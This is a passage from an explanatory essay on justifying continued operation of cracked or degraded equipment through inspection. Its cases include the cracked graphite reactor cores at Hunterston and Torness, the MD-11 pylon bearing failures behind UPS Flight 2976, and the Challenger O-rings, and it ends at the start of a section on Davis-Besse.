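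Opponents, including the environmental group Friends of the Earth, replied that Edison had not repaired the underlying fault and was proposing an experiment on an operating reactor. They wanted a licence amendment with a public hearing. Engineering calculations had already failed to predict the wear once, and Edison was relying on new ones to conclude that 70% power was low enough. The comparison with Unit 3's 11 months was also weaker than it looked, because Unit 3's tubes were new at the start and Unit 2's had already been in use for about two years.

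In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the review of the restart plan amounted to a licence amendment proceeding, which entitled the public to a hearing. The board did not decide whether operating at 70% power was safe. In June Edison announced that it would close both units permanently, so nobody learned whether the tubes would have lasted 150 days.

The plan was better than an arbitrary power cut because it was based on a diagnosis, which the inspection after 150 days would have tested. The pump engineer could also run the pump more slowly. This would probably help if the crack grows a little with every turn under load. But if the crack grows when the pump starts, running at 70% would change little, and the slower speed might bring the shaft closer to a speed at which it vibrates. Before counting a lower load in favor of continued operation, a judge should ask which mechanism it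 is supposed to slow and what the inspectors would expect to find if that explanation were wrong.

### Starting short and lengthening the interval

When the growth rate is unknown, the most natural approach is to inspect very often at first, then less often if the results are good. Airlines have extended engine limits this way, as with the 1,500-hour limit on the CF6-6. But a clean inspection may mean that inspectors measured known damage and found little change, or only that they found no damage.

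Repeated measurements of known damage can gradually provide the missing growth rate. Suppose the crack in the pump shaft measures 10 millimetres, and each reading may be wrong by up to 1 millimetre either way. If the engineer gets the same reading three months later, the crack could still have grown by up to 2 millimetres. If the reading is the same after a year, the crack could have grown by at most 2 millimetres over the whole year, or an average of half a millimetre per three-month interval. The engineer then has some grounds for a longer interval, and a more precise probe would have provided them sooner.

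The average growth rate over a year can still be misleading, because a crack that grows mainly during rare pressure surges may not grow at all that year and then lengthen suddenly. The engineer should therefore check that the year included the operating conditions expected in the next interval, and should allow for the crack growing faster as it lengthens.

Finding no damage is weaker evidence for a longer interval. Imagine machines whose defects always become detectable four months before they cause a failure. Inspectors who come every three months and miss nothing will catch every defect in time, so there will be no failures, just as there would be none if the warning period were 40 months. Suppose the operator takes this record as grounds for moving to six-monthly inspections. Any defect that becomes detectable in the first two months after an inspection now causes a failure before the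 next one, so a third of defects escape. The operator could not have predicted this from the number of failures under the old schedule, but might have predicted it from the size of the defects that inspectors found.

An operator with several machines can try the longer interval on one or two of them and keep the rest on the old schedule. This limits the damage if the longer interval is too long, but a trial on one or two machines will not reveal a risk that affects one in fifty. The trial also works badly if it uses new machines while the oldest ones stay on the short schedule.

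British regulators have dealt with requests for longer intervals on pressure vessels and similar plant. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, published report 363/2001 on risk-based inspection, in which the likelihood and consequences of failure determine what to inspect and how often. According to *HSE best practice for risk-based inspection*, by the engineering research organisation TWI, TWI wrote the report with Royal and Sun Alliance Engineering to provide guidelines for planning such inspections. HSE's *Risk based inspection (RBI)*, a circular for its own inspectors, includes some of the report's main findings and an audit tool that operators can use to check their own process.

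TWI also describes a six-step process for justifying longer intervals between internal examinations. In the first step, a team that includes specialists in inspection and in materials and corrosion assesses whether the equipment is free from active degradation in service. Unexplained deterioration is therefore an obstacle from the start, before anyone discusses the number of clean inspections. The pump engineer would have to explain the crack, or at least show that it had stopped growing, before asking to extend the interval from three months to six.

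None of this justifies the first interval, because the operator chooses it before there is any inspection record. However short the interval is, the shaft could break on the first day. A short first interval reduces the time at risk and brings the first measurement sooner. If a failure in that time would be intolerable, the operator needs evidence of another kind before starting the machine.

The table sets out what a judge would need to believe before accepting each kind of evidence.

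| Evidence offered | What it can support | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that have lasted longer | A limit well below the shortest life observed | The sample includes weak parts, and future loads will be no worse |
| Failure-free operation | An upper limit of about 3/*n* on the chance of failure per interval | The chance of failure stays the same, and the intervals are independent |
| Stepwise confidence | A further period whose length depends on the clean record and prior confidence | The prior confidence is justified, and neither the system nor its use gets worse |
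| Proof test | A maximum size for the remaining defect | The test loads the defect in the way that matters and does little harm, and someone knows the growth rate afterwards |
| Reduced load | Slower damage, or none below a threshold | The load that the operator reduces is the one that drives the damage |
| Short intervals, then longer ones | A limit on growth, if inspectors measure the same damage repeatedly | Growth will not suddenly speed up, and the first interval was short enough |

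## Limiting the permission to operate

A regulator who accepts an argument based on inspection still has to decide how much operation it justifies. Permission to "keep running and keep inspecting" has no fixed end and doesn't specify which inspection findings would end it. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has had to write narrower permissions for reactors whose cores are gradually cracking. It publishes many of its reasons but has redacted much of the recent material.

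### Bricks that nobody can replace

EDF Energy runs Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, whose cores are made of graphite bricks. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) describes the two reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland. Each core has about 3,000 fuel bricks, 825 millimetres high and 460 across, which form vertical channels for the fuel. Control rods slide in separate channels.

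The graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the reaction going. It stores heat, so the core warms up slowly if cooling fails. The bricks also direct the gas that cools the fuel. Above all, they must keep the channels straight enough for the control rods to go in and stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons.

Radiation shrinks the graphite, which creates stress inside each brick. The stress concentrates at the keyways, slots in the brick's outer surface that help connect it to its neighbours. Late in the reactor's life, a crack can start there and run through the full height and thickness of the brick. ONR calls this keyway root cracking. A brick with one crack that has opened by less than 6 millimetres behaves much like an intact brick. Wider cracks matter more, as do second and third cracks, which split the brick into pieces that can move separately. Enough such cracks could distort a control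 rod channel, especially in an earthquake, and loose debris could obstruct the cooling gas.

Engineers can't replace a cracked brick. The bricks interlock, a steel restraint holds them together, and the core is highly radioactive and sits inside a concrete vessel with walls more than three metres thick. EDF can therefore only run a cracked core or close it, whereas the water company can order a new pump shaft.

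EDF therefore knew the failure mechanism before the cracking began. What it didn't know was how fast the cracks would accumulate.

### From a damage limit to a running time

The scheme starts with a damage limit, the largest amount of cracking at which EDF has shown that the control rods still go in. Engineers model a core with a chosen number and mixture of cracked bricks and calculate how far its channels would distort in normal running and in an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years. In 2020 ONR called this limit the "currently established damage tolerance level". The term is accurate because a core with more cracks might also be safe, but nobody has yet shown it.

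EDF then set a lower operating allowance, which the core was not supposed to exceed in service. For Hunterston's Reactor 3, the damage limit was 700 cracked bricks and the allowance was 350. The allowance also restricted more serious damage, permitting at most 100 bricks with a single crack open by more than 12 millimetres, 20 with a single crack open by more than 18 millimetres, and 180 with two cracks.

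Inspectors examine a sample of channels, and a statistical model uses the results to estimate the cracking in the whole core and predict how it will grow. The justified period is how long the reactor can run before a cautious forecast of the cracking exceeds the allowance. When that period ends, EDF shuts the reactor down and repeats the inspection and forecast.

Suppose a core has 250 cracked bricks and the forecast adds 200 for every terawatt-day of energy the reactor produces. The total would reach 350 after half a terawatt-day. If cracks actually appeared twice as fast, there would be 450, which is over the allowance but well short of 700. The gap between the allowance and 700 is meant to allow for forecast errors of this kind.

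Core burn-up is the energy a reactor has produced since it first started. A year at 80% power adds slightly under half a terawatt-day. Burn-up is a better measure than calendar time here because radiation causes the damage, so idle time doesn't count against the permission. The 150 days that Edison proposed for San Onofre would have been easier to understand, but the amount a reactor runs in 150 days can vary widely.

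### Hunterston B, 2014 to 2022

The first keyway root crack at Hunterston appeared in Reactor 4 in August 2014, in one of a few bricks that engineers already expected to shrink unusually fast. Inspectors first found one in an ordinary fuel brick in Reactor 3 in October 2015, and in Reactor 4 in September 2017.

In March 2018 an inspection of Reactor 3 indicated that more than 350 bricks were cracked. ONR says the total was still well below 700. The forecast had been too low because it left out a second process, in which a cracked brick opens and can crack the bricks next to it. EDF kept the reactor shut and added these induced cracks to its model.

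EDF shut down Reactor 4 for inspection that October and found it within its allowance. ONR later agreed to about four months' operation, which would bring Reactor 4 to roughly the condition Reactor 3 was in when it stopped. This let EDF test its revised forecasts in a less damaged core. Later inspections at Hunterston and its sister station, Hinkley Point B, found cracking within the predicted range.

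In August 2020, more than two years after the shutdown, ONR agreed to about six months' operation for Reactor 3. EDF predicted the worst likely condition of the core at the end of that period and compared it directly with a new damage limit of 1,331 cracked bricks, instead of setting an operating allowance as it had before. ONR was satisfied because a substantial margin remained, and described the old allowance as an arbitrary core state.

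I think dropping it was a real loss, even so.

An inspector can compare a count with a fixed allowance and know at once that something has gone wrong. Without a fixed allowance, EDF and ONR have to decide after each inspection whether the results are close enough to the forecast.

In the new analysis, EDF also found that its earlier model of the core in an earthquake did not properly include the rocking of the building, and that the keys on the ends of the bricks could be up to 45% weaker than it had assumed. With both corrections, many more keys would fail in an earthquake, and EDF estimated that this might leave up to 100 more bricks with two or more cracks. Together with the 49 already forecast, the total would be about 150, which is half the damage limit of 300.

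ONR's graphite inspector accepted the case but thought the method was "approaching its limit of viability". Unlike earlier cases, this one showed no margin beyond the damage limit. The inspector also thought an unlucky arrangement of cracked bricks could double the distortion predicted for normal operation, but judged that there was enough margin for that much distortion.

ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) covers the last period, again about six months for each reactor. EDF had changed its model once more, adding friction between the bricks and a better representation of bricks with several cracks. The damage limit was now 1,900. Neither reactor could restart until ONR had compared the results of that spring's inspections with the forecasts. EDF had already announced that Hunterston would stop generating and begin removing its fuel by 7 January 2022.

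| Reactor 3 | Operating allowance | Damage limit | Cautious forecast for the end of the period | Burn-up limit (terawatt-days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before March 2018 | 350 | 700 | Too low: left out induced cracks | 16.7 |
| August 2020 | None | 1,331 | 781 | 16.425 |
| April 2021 | None | 1,900 | 947 | 16.7 |

### Heysham 2 and Torness

The graphite safety cases for EDF's newer stations, Heysham 2 in England and Torness in Scotland, have changed in a similar way. The first complete case assumed an essentially intact core. A later one, the subject of ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7810* (2022), covered operation after keyway root cracking had begun.

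In 2024 EDF obtained permission to raise the burn-up limit from 16.5 to 18 terawatt-days, which allows about three more years of operation. According to ONR's *Review and Consideration of EC 371321/371221* (2024), the damage limit is now 1,656 cracked bricks, which is every fuel brick in the central part of the core. EDF assumed that about 440 of them had two cracks and 166 had more. It analysed the core at 18.5 terawatt-days to leave a margin of roughly a year. After each inspection, EDF sets a justified period of operation, which must also stay within separate limits on debris and graphite weight loss.

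A count of cracked bricks in the central core can't exceed this limit, because there are no more bricks to crack. The count can still show that a forecast was wrong, but the safety margin now depends on how many bricks have several cracks and how wide the cracks are. EDF acknowledged that its forecasts of crack width were very uncertain.

ONR expects every control rod to go all the way in, every time, because the rods are the only protection EDF claims for the 1-in-10,000-year earthquake. However, *EC 371321 / 371221 Long Term KWR Cracking Safety Case Graphite Assessment* (2024), by ONR's graphite inspector, finds "reasonable confidence" that the rods will go in, but "not a guarantee". It also warns of the possibility that "the core state that evolves will differ from that assumed in the ...". Regular inspection is supposed to reveal such a difference in time.

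While ONR was assessing the case, EDF found errors in the supporting calculations. Engineers had tested the model with all its connections weakened by 20% and found little difference, so ONR allowed the case to proceed while EDF repeated the analysis. The new results were due in about two months, and the inspector judged that few new cracks would appear in that time. This judgement seems reasonable, but it is much easier to defend for a short permission than for a long one.

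Inspections have since found more cracking than EDF forecast. In March 2025 inspectors saw 59 cracks in a sample of Torness Reactor 1, from which EDF estimated about 585 in the central core. By August the estimate was 782, according to The Ferret's *Alarm over bid to keep cracked reactors running*, an article based on files that ONR released. ONR's graphite experts saw "a continuation of the trend of under-predicting cracking" in EDF's forecasts. EDF said its predictions were low because they left out the effect of the fuel's age. The files also describe a disagreement over EDF's attempt to relax the damage limit again. ONR says that degradation at the high end of expectations had undermined confidence in EDF's ability to stay within the limits.

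Torness Reactor 2 is less cracked than Reactor 1. ONR's *Torness Reactor 2 Periodic Shutdown* (2026) reports that inspectors examined 20 fuel channels and found 13 cracked bricks, 12 of them new. This was within EDF's predicted range but above its central estimate. ONR recommended consent to restart and kept open a formal issue about the forecasts. ONR told The Ferret that the number of cracked bricks at Torness did not challenge the safety margins, and EDF said it was highly confident that it could shut the reactors down in all circumstances.

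As of July 2026, EDF expected to close Heysham 1 and Hartlepool in March 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF extends life of UK's Heysham 1 and Hartlepool* (2026). That date is EDF's plan, not a permission from ONR. At half a terawatt-day a year, a reactor that reached 16.5 terawatt-days in 2024 would reach 18 in about 2027, so the most heavily used reactors will probably need another safety case to run until 2030.

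### Did the limits work?

Supporters of the scheme can say that it worked as intended. Although the forecast missed a whole process, the allowance exposed the mistake while cracking was still well below the damage limit, and Reactor 3 stayed shut for more than two years. Critics can point out that each time the cracks approached a limit, EDF produced a higher one. The August 2020 forecast of 781 cracked bricks exceeded the old damage limit of 700, so ONR could not have approved that period under it.

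The record supports the first view of the shutdown, except that the allowance didn't stop Reactor 3 while it was running. EDF had already shut it down for inspection when the cracks were found, so the reactor had been operating above its allowance for an unknown time. The gap between 350 and 700 protected it during that time.

EDF's corrections for the rocking of the building and the weaker keys were unfavourable. If it had revised the limits only to get the reactors back, its corrections would probably all have been favourable. These two also mean that the old limit of 700 rested on a model with serious mistakes, which the long shutdown gave EDF time to correct. EDF also did not operate up to the new limits. The last forecast for Reactor 3 was about half of the 1,900 limit, and the reactor's final burn-up limit was 16.7 terawatt-days, the same as before the 2018 shutdown.

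Critics have a stronger case about what the limits mean. A limit that rises from 700 to 1,900 in about three years reflects what engineers can currently demonstrate, and nobody knows how many cracks would block a control rod. Years of operation without an accident add little evidence, because the severe earthquake that the limits are meant to cover has not happened. ONR also agreed to every restart described here. Nobody can therefore tell from the rising limit alone whether the operator has learned something or has grown used to the damage, as NASA did with the Shuttle's eroded O-rings. Judging that requires knowing what new evidence justified each increase and whether someone independent checked it. At Hunterston, ONR's advisers made their own forecasts and compared them with EDF's.

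Torness is a harder case because the damage limit already includes every brick in the central core and the forecasts have tended to be too low. EDF should have to show that its forecasts have improved before it gets a higher limit there.

### When inspection itself expires

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet on a flight between two Hawaiian islands. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the cabin to her death. The pilots landed the airplane, and everyone else survived. The airplane had made almost 90,000 flights, most of them short.

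Glue and rivets held the overlapping skin panels together. Where the glue had failed, the rivets carried more of the load, and small fatigue cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes. The designers had expected a single tear to turn when it reached the next reinforcing strap, opening a flap that would release the pressure safely. Instead, the small cracks joined. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage.

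A panel with a row of rivet holes 20 millimetres apart, measured edge to edge, might tolerate one 200-millimetre crack if the rest of the row were sound. But if a 5-millimetre crack grows from both sides of every hole, half of the metal between the holes is gone, although no crack is longer than 5 millimetres. The critical length has fallen towards the smallest length that inspectors can find, so the warning period shrinks even if each crack grows no faster. Repairing one crack also leaves the others. If inspectors have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 cracks, and the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is only 12%.

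In 2010 the FAA required manufacturers of large transport airplanes to set a "limit of validity", the number of flights or flying hours up to which the evidence supports the maintenance programme. Unlike a safe life, which limits the use of a part, it limits how long inspections can justify flying the airplane. An airline can't fly past the limit, even if the airplane has passed every inspection, unless the FAA approves a higher one based on new evidence.

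Graphite cores have a similar problem. One narrow crack hardly matters, but hundreds can interact, and some bricks crack their neighbours. A burn-up limit requires EDF to make its safety case again even if every inspection so far has gone well.

The pump engineer needs an expiry date because a permission to run until the new shaft arrives could last for years if the supplier is late.

### Inspection as one part of the argument

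ONR's safety assessment principles treat "forewarning of failure" as a claim that needs its own evidence. If an operator says that monitoring will give warning of a significant failure, ONR expects a detailed assessment of whether it will, which a schedule of inspections does not provide.

The UK's Technical Advisory Group on the Structural Integrity of Nuclear Plant (TAGSI) put forewarning into a wider argument for components whose failure would be intolerable, such as reactor pressure vessels. The argument has four parts:

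- **Design and manufacture:** sound materials, methods and quality control make serious defects unlikely.
- **Functional testing:** the component has carried a demanding load, as in a proof test.
- **Failure analysis:** calculations show that it can tolerate any defect likely to be present.
- **Forewarning of failure:** inspection, leak detection or other monitoring would reveal deterioration in time.

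Each part protects against errors in the others, so a weakness shared by two of them is especially serious. If engineers use the same wrong growth rate to calculate the critical time and to set the inspection interval, both the analysis and the forewarning fail.

TAGSI wrote about metal components, but its argument is also useful for assessing the graphite cores. Decades of radiation have changed the material that the designers chose. EDF can test whether control rods move today but can't test them in a severe earthquake. It therefore has to rely mostly on analysis and inspection, which are not fully independent because the forecasts use inspection results. At Hunterston, twelve of the 81 control rods were more flexible than the rest and could shut the reactor down by themselves, and operators could then inject nitrogen to keep it shut down. EDF treated these measures as a backup and still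 had to show that all the rods would enter the core.

The pump has less support, because inspection is the only one of the four parts that the engineer can offer.

### A model permission

Suppose the engineer now measures the loads on the shaft and has a specialist analyse the crack. The analysis shows that the shaft could carry its worst load with a crack 20 millimetres long. The present crack measures 10 millimetres, give or take 1, and should grow by no more than 1 millimetre in three months. The company could then write a permission like this:

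| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The company may run this pump, with this shaft, at no more than its present speed and pressure. The permission covers the known crack only. |
| Damage limit | 20 mm, from the specialist's analysis. |
| Operating allowance | 15 mm. Because of measurement error, no reading may exceed 14 mm. |
| Expiry | The permission ends after 90 days, 2,000 running hours or 360 starts, whichever comes first. |
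| Inspection | A qualified inspector measures the crack and examines the rest of the accessible shaft before any further running. |
| Stop conditions | The operator stops the pump after a pressure surge above the analysed load, a vibration alarm, or any discovery that undermines the analysis. It stays stopped if a reading exceeds 13 mm, if inspectors find another crack, or if they cannot complete the inspection. |
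| Extension | Only the company's independent safety reviewer may extend the permission, after receiving the new measurements and a revised case. The engineer in charge and the manager responsible for water supply may not. |
| No decision | If the reviewer has not decided by the expiry date, the pump stays off. |

The 13-millimetre stop condition is deliberately below the allowance. The crack could be 11 millimetres long now and 12 in three months, so the highest reading consistent with the forecast is 13. A higher reading would mean the forecast was wrong, as it was at Hunterston, and the company should find out why before it uses up the remaining margin.

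The permission has limits on running hours and number of starts, as well as days, because either running time or starts might be driving the crack. Separating the engineer from the decision to extend matters more as expiry approaches, when the cost of stopping is obvious and the chance of a fracture is still only an estimate.

Before the new measurements and analysis, the engineer could have written most of this permission, including the expiry date and the reviewer's name. But the engineer would have had to guess the damage limit, the allowance and the 13-millimetre stop condition, and the reviewer should have refused to sign the permission.

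## Acting on what an inspection finds

The model permission for the water company's cracked pump requires the operator to stop the pump if inspectors find another crack. Suppose that after 90 days the known crack measures 11 millimetres, as forecast, but inspectors also find a 3-millimetre crack near the coupling at the far end of the shaft. A machinist could grind out the new crack in an afternoon, and the company would like to do that and restart the pump.

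The specialist had blamed the first crack on the jolt at each start, which is severe at one sharp corner and mild at the coupling. A crack at the coupling suggests that something else is damaging the shaft, perhaps at the first crack too. Grinding removes the new crack, but the analysis is probably wrong, and the damage limit, the operating allowance and the 90 days all depend on it.

Rough numbers show how much one small crack can matter. Say the engineer was 95% sure of the analysis, that the chance of a crack at the coupling was 1% if the analysis was right, and that it was 50% if the analysis was wrong. The probability that the analysis is right is now

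(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 28%

If a wrong analysis would go with such a crack only 20% of the time, the answer is still just 49%.

An unexpected finding is evidence about the failure mechanism as well as the part, so it reopens the safety case. A finding can be unexpected because of its kind, place, size or timing. A tyre that wears out after the usual number of landings, by contrast, is an expected finding and only needs replacing.

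### UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, a UPS McDonnell Douglas MD-11F cargo airplane lost its left engine and pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing, while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The airplane climbed no higher than about 30 feet and crashed into an industrial area. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later.

Any account of the cause is still provisional. At the end of a hearing in May 2026, the NTSB (2026) said it hoped to finish its final report by May 2027. It was still investigating on the first anniversary of the crash, according to LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*. But the evidence released so far leaves little doubt about which parts broke.

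Two side-by-side lugs at the rear of the pylon hold a spherical bearing, and a bolt through the bearing joins the pylon to the wing. The bearing is a ball inside a steel ring, called a race, which has a grease groove around its inner surface. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started at the edge of this groove, around the entire circumference, and covered about 75% of the fracture surface. The race had split into a front half and a rear half. A split race no longer spreads the load evenly between the lugs. The lugs then also cracked from fatigue, and both broke just after the airplane's nose came up.

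Boeing, which took over responsibility for the MD-11 when it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had known for 23 years that these races could break. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) traces the history from documents and testimony at the hearing. The first report, in 2002, came from an operator that had found a race broken in half and the forward lug bent, which left a gap of 0.032 inches (0.8 millimetres) between the tops of the lugs. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing at once and replacing the whole bulkhead (the fitting that includes the lugs) at the next heavy maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing put the event through its safety review process for aircraft in service, and the company no longer has its analysis from the time.

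In September 2007 a maintenance company found a broken bearing race and a cracked lug on an MD-11 that had made 6,058 flights. The crack was too large to grind out, so Boeing recommended a new bulkhead. This time the case went to Boeing's internal safety review board, which concluded that it was "not a safety issue" because a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail. In support, Boeing told the FAA that its analysis showed a crack in a lug would hardly grow, and that the joint would hold if one of the two lugs failed. It also said mechanics would notice any problem, because two kinds of visual inspection, each due every 60 months, were staggered so that somebody examined the assembly every 30 months.

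The first reason is hard to reconcile with the lug that prompted the review. Within 6,058 flights, its crack had become too large to grind out.

The second was a fail-safe argument, which works only if the other lug is sound when the first one breaks. Both lugs held the same bearing, so one split race could overload both. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that her agency had also expected one lug to carry the load after the other failed, and had expected the first failure to be obvious (NTD, *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*, 2026). Boeing officials told the hearing that the designers had never considered the pylon separating completely from the wing (Godlewski, *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component*).

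The third reason described inspections that UPS was not doing. UPS's programme called for both kinds of visual inspection every 72 months, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports*, and mechanics had last done them on this airplane in 2021. The contractor that did the work later said UPS had asked it to look for corrosion, not for signs of a broken bearing. The bearings are deep inside the pylon, where problems are hard to see without removing the engine. Even if mechanics had been told to look for a broken race, relying on the inspection would have required evidence that they could detect one by eye.

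Violette testified that information about an actual crack in the lug in 2007 never reached the review process, and that the conclusion "might very well have been different" if it had. The crack was the most important part of the finding because it made the broken race more than a bearing problem. The two together were evidence that one might cause the other.

### What Boeing told the airlines

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and recommended the new version to airlines in May 2008. It did so in a service letter, which manufacturers normally use for routine information, rather than a service bulletin, which would have signalled something more serious. In the letter, Boeing described one incident, left out the cracked lug and said that existing inspections were enough to find a completely broken race.

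Within nine months Boeing had three more reports. One came from a UPS airplane, and in another the lugs had bent far enough to leave a 0.027-inch gap. Boeing revised the letter in February 2011 to cover four failures on three airplanes, again without mentioning damage to lugs. It recommended the new bearing for any airplane whose old one had become unserviceable, but did not prohibit airlines from fitting another of the old design. According to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026), the lead investigator said UPS reviewed both letters and decided it did not need to do more.

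Investigators eventually found ten earlier fractures of this kind on other MD-11s. Boeing had received reports of seven and the FAA of four. Only two had been reported to both, and one, on a FedEx airplane in December 2022, had been reported to neither. Boeing considered two of the ten in its formal safety process and treated them as a single case.

FAA officials testified that four reports spread over many years would not have shown a trend. That is probably true, especially since the people who filed them used inconsistent part names and codes, which made related reports hard to find. But in at least three of the ten fractures, a lug was also bent or cracked, and any one of those cases was enough, even without a trend, to question whether a broken bearing left the lugs unharmed.

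### Raising the inspection threshold

In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to postpone the first detailed inspection of 104 structural elements of the MD-11, including the lugs. These inspections use nondestructive techniques that can find cracks too small to see. For the lugs, Boeing proposed raising the inspection threshold from 19,900 flights to 29,260. According to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), Boeing wanted to let airlines do more major maintenance at once, so planes would spend less time out of service.

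Boeing supported the request with a fatigue-life calculation based on certification data. The FAA relies heavily on the applicant's analysis in such reviews, and it approved the change. In AVweb's *Guest Post*, Teresa Konopka, a safety engineer who used to work for Boeing, lists the five fractures reported before the request, at 6,058, 8,515, 8,663, 11,172 and 13,650 flights. All happened well before the old threshold.

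A lug had cracked at 6,058 flights, less than a third of the old threshold, so the request can't be defended on the grounds that the threshold applied to the lugs and the fractures were in bearings. The FAA's own guidance on fatigue problems in service calls for thresholds that agree with service experience. Boeing had classed the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, parts whose failure could destroy the airplane. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports that an FAA witness told the hearing the bearing should have been in that class too, because its failure could weaken the lugs.

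The airplane that crashed had made 21,043 flights, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. Under the old threshold, mechanics would have had to inspect its lugs in detail at least 1,143 flights earlier. Nobody knows whether they would have found anything, because the lugs may have cracked later and no one has published a crack growth rate for a lug with a split race inside it. Still, the change removed the only scheduled inspection before the accident that was designed to find cracks of this kind.

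### Four accounts of the same history

After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken races on three. Inspectors also found one on a DC-10, the model the MD-11 was developed from. Finding three in one fleet at one time, after only ten reports in 23 years, suggests that routine inspections had been missing many.

Scott Hirsch, a Boeing director, testified that he could not explain how his predecessors had decided which incidents to report, and that all the incidents behind the 2011 letter would be reportable today. UPS said it had relied on Boeing's assurance that a broken bearing did not threaten the airplane, and one of its executives called the letters "almost benign". UPS also pointed out that Boeing had put a better inspection procedure in the maintenance manual, but never in the federally approved schedule that would have made it compulsory. The contractor, ST Engineering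 San Antonio Aerospace, said it had done the inspections UPS ordered. Both UPS and the contractor noted that Boeing had called the existing inspections sufficient in the same letter in which it said they needed changing. FAA officials acknowledged they had misunderstood the risk.

These accounts are mostly compatible. The other three organisations each relied on a conclusion Boeing reached in 2007 without checking it. UPS has the weakest excuse, because one of the broken bearings was on its own airplane, and its engineers could have examined the lugs around it without waiting for Boeing. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA accident investigator, thinks all four share the responsibility.

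### The return to flight

The FAA reacted to the accident itself much faster. On 8 November, four days after the crash, it prohibited MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected and corrected them by a method the agency approved. On 14 November it extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10 because their pylons were similar (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2025). The order covered 167 airplanes registered in the United States and stated that the cause was still under investigation. The agency therefore grounded the fleet because other airplanes might fail in the same way.

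In April 2026 the office of Rep. McGarvey of Kentucky published a letter urging the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. In May the agency instead approved a plan from Boeing. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that airlines must replace the bearing before an MD-11 can fly. FedEx also inspects the rear bulkheads and test-flies each airplane, Rosenblatt reports in *FAA approves Boeing's fix to return the MD-11 to service*. Afterwards airlines must inspect more often, and NTD reports that they must replace the bearings every 4,000 flights. FedEx resumed flights on 10 May and plans to keep the type until 2032, while UPS has retired its MD-11s.

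The plan adds an age limit for the bearing, so its safety no longer depends only on a mechanic noticing a broken race. The limit of 4,000 flights is about two-thirds of the age at which the earliest reported fracture was found. Feynman suggested limiting the Shuttle's turbine blades to half the shortest observed life, which here would be about 3,000 flights. The comparison is rough, because a new bearing may last longer than the old ones did. Boeing declined to describe its fix in detail, so outsiders cannot easily judge the limit.

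### The Shuttle's O-rings

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, were supposed to seal each joint. The designers did not intend gas to reach the rubber, but it eroded one of the rings on the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, and rings eroded again on later flights.

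In one case the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Engineers had found in tests that a ring did not fail until it was cut a full radius deep. According to Feynman, officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman called the erosion "a clue that something was wrong" and compared it to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it was supposed to carry undamaged. A safety factor is extra strength beyond what the expected load requires, to allow for weak material, unexpected loads and mistakes in the calculation. The beam cracked under the expected load, so no engineer would say that the bridge had a safety factor of three. The crack means something in the design is wrong, and nobody knows how far the next one will go.

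NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion. But Feynman found that a key formula in it came from fitting a line through data from a similar material, and that some of the points were twice as high as the line and others half as high. From that cause alone, erosion could easily be twice the predicted depth, which would reduce a safety factor of three to one and a half. The model also could not explain why some joints eroded and others did not.

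The other argument for the joint was that it had a second O-ring, which resembles the argument about the MD-11's second lug. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through the first ring in one joint and eroded the second. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, but according to the presidential commission, the manager of the booster project waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. A stop condition gives little protection if the manager responsible for keeping the flights on schedule can waive it.

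In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how NASA came to accept booster damage. She called it the "normalization of deviance". Each time the boosters came back damaged, engineers formally acknowledged a risk, studied the evidence, found reasons to accept the risk and recommended flying. They then judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted. Many flights also came back with no erosion, so the problem never seemed to be getting steadily worse.

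Vaughan and Feynman disagree about what went wrong. Feynman thought NASA's managers overestimated the Shuttle's reliability, and he wanted them to face the engineering facts. Vaughan thought the people involved were mostly careful and followed NASA's rules. Better managers might have stopped the flights if Feynman is right, but if Vaughan is right, conscientious people elsewhere will do the same thing, and an organisation needs a safeguard that does not depend on their character.

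Vaughan's account fits the MD-11 evidence better so far, since the hearing produced no sign that anyone deliberately hid a danger they had recognised. Its weakness as a warning is that engineers routinely accept small departures from a design and most are harmless, so a long history of them doesn't prove that an accident is coming. A more useful safeguard is to compare every new finding with what the designers originally claimed, not with the last finding that somebody accepted. By that standard, the first millimetre of O-ring erosion was already a failure, because the original claim was that no gas would reach the rings.

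### Davis-Besse

At Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, the lid, or head, of the reactor vessel was a steel dome more than six inches (150 millimetres) thick, with a thin stainless-steel lining. Control rods entered the reactor through nozzles in the head. In early 2001 inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles of the same general type. If such a crack grew far enough around a nozzle, the pressure could eject the nozzle and release the reactor's coolant.

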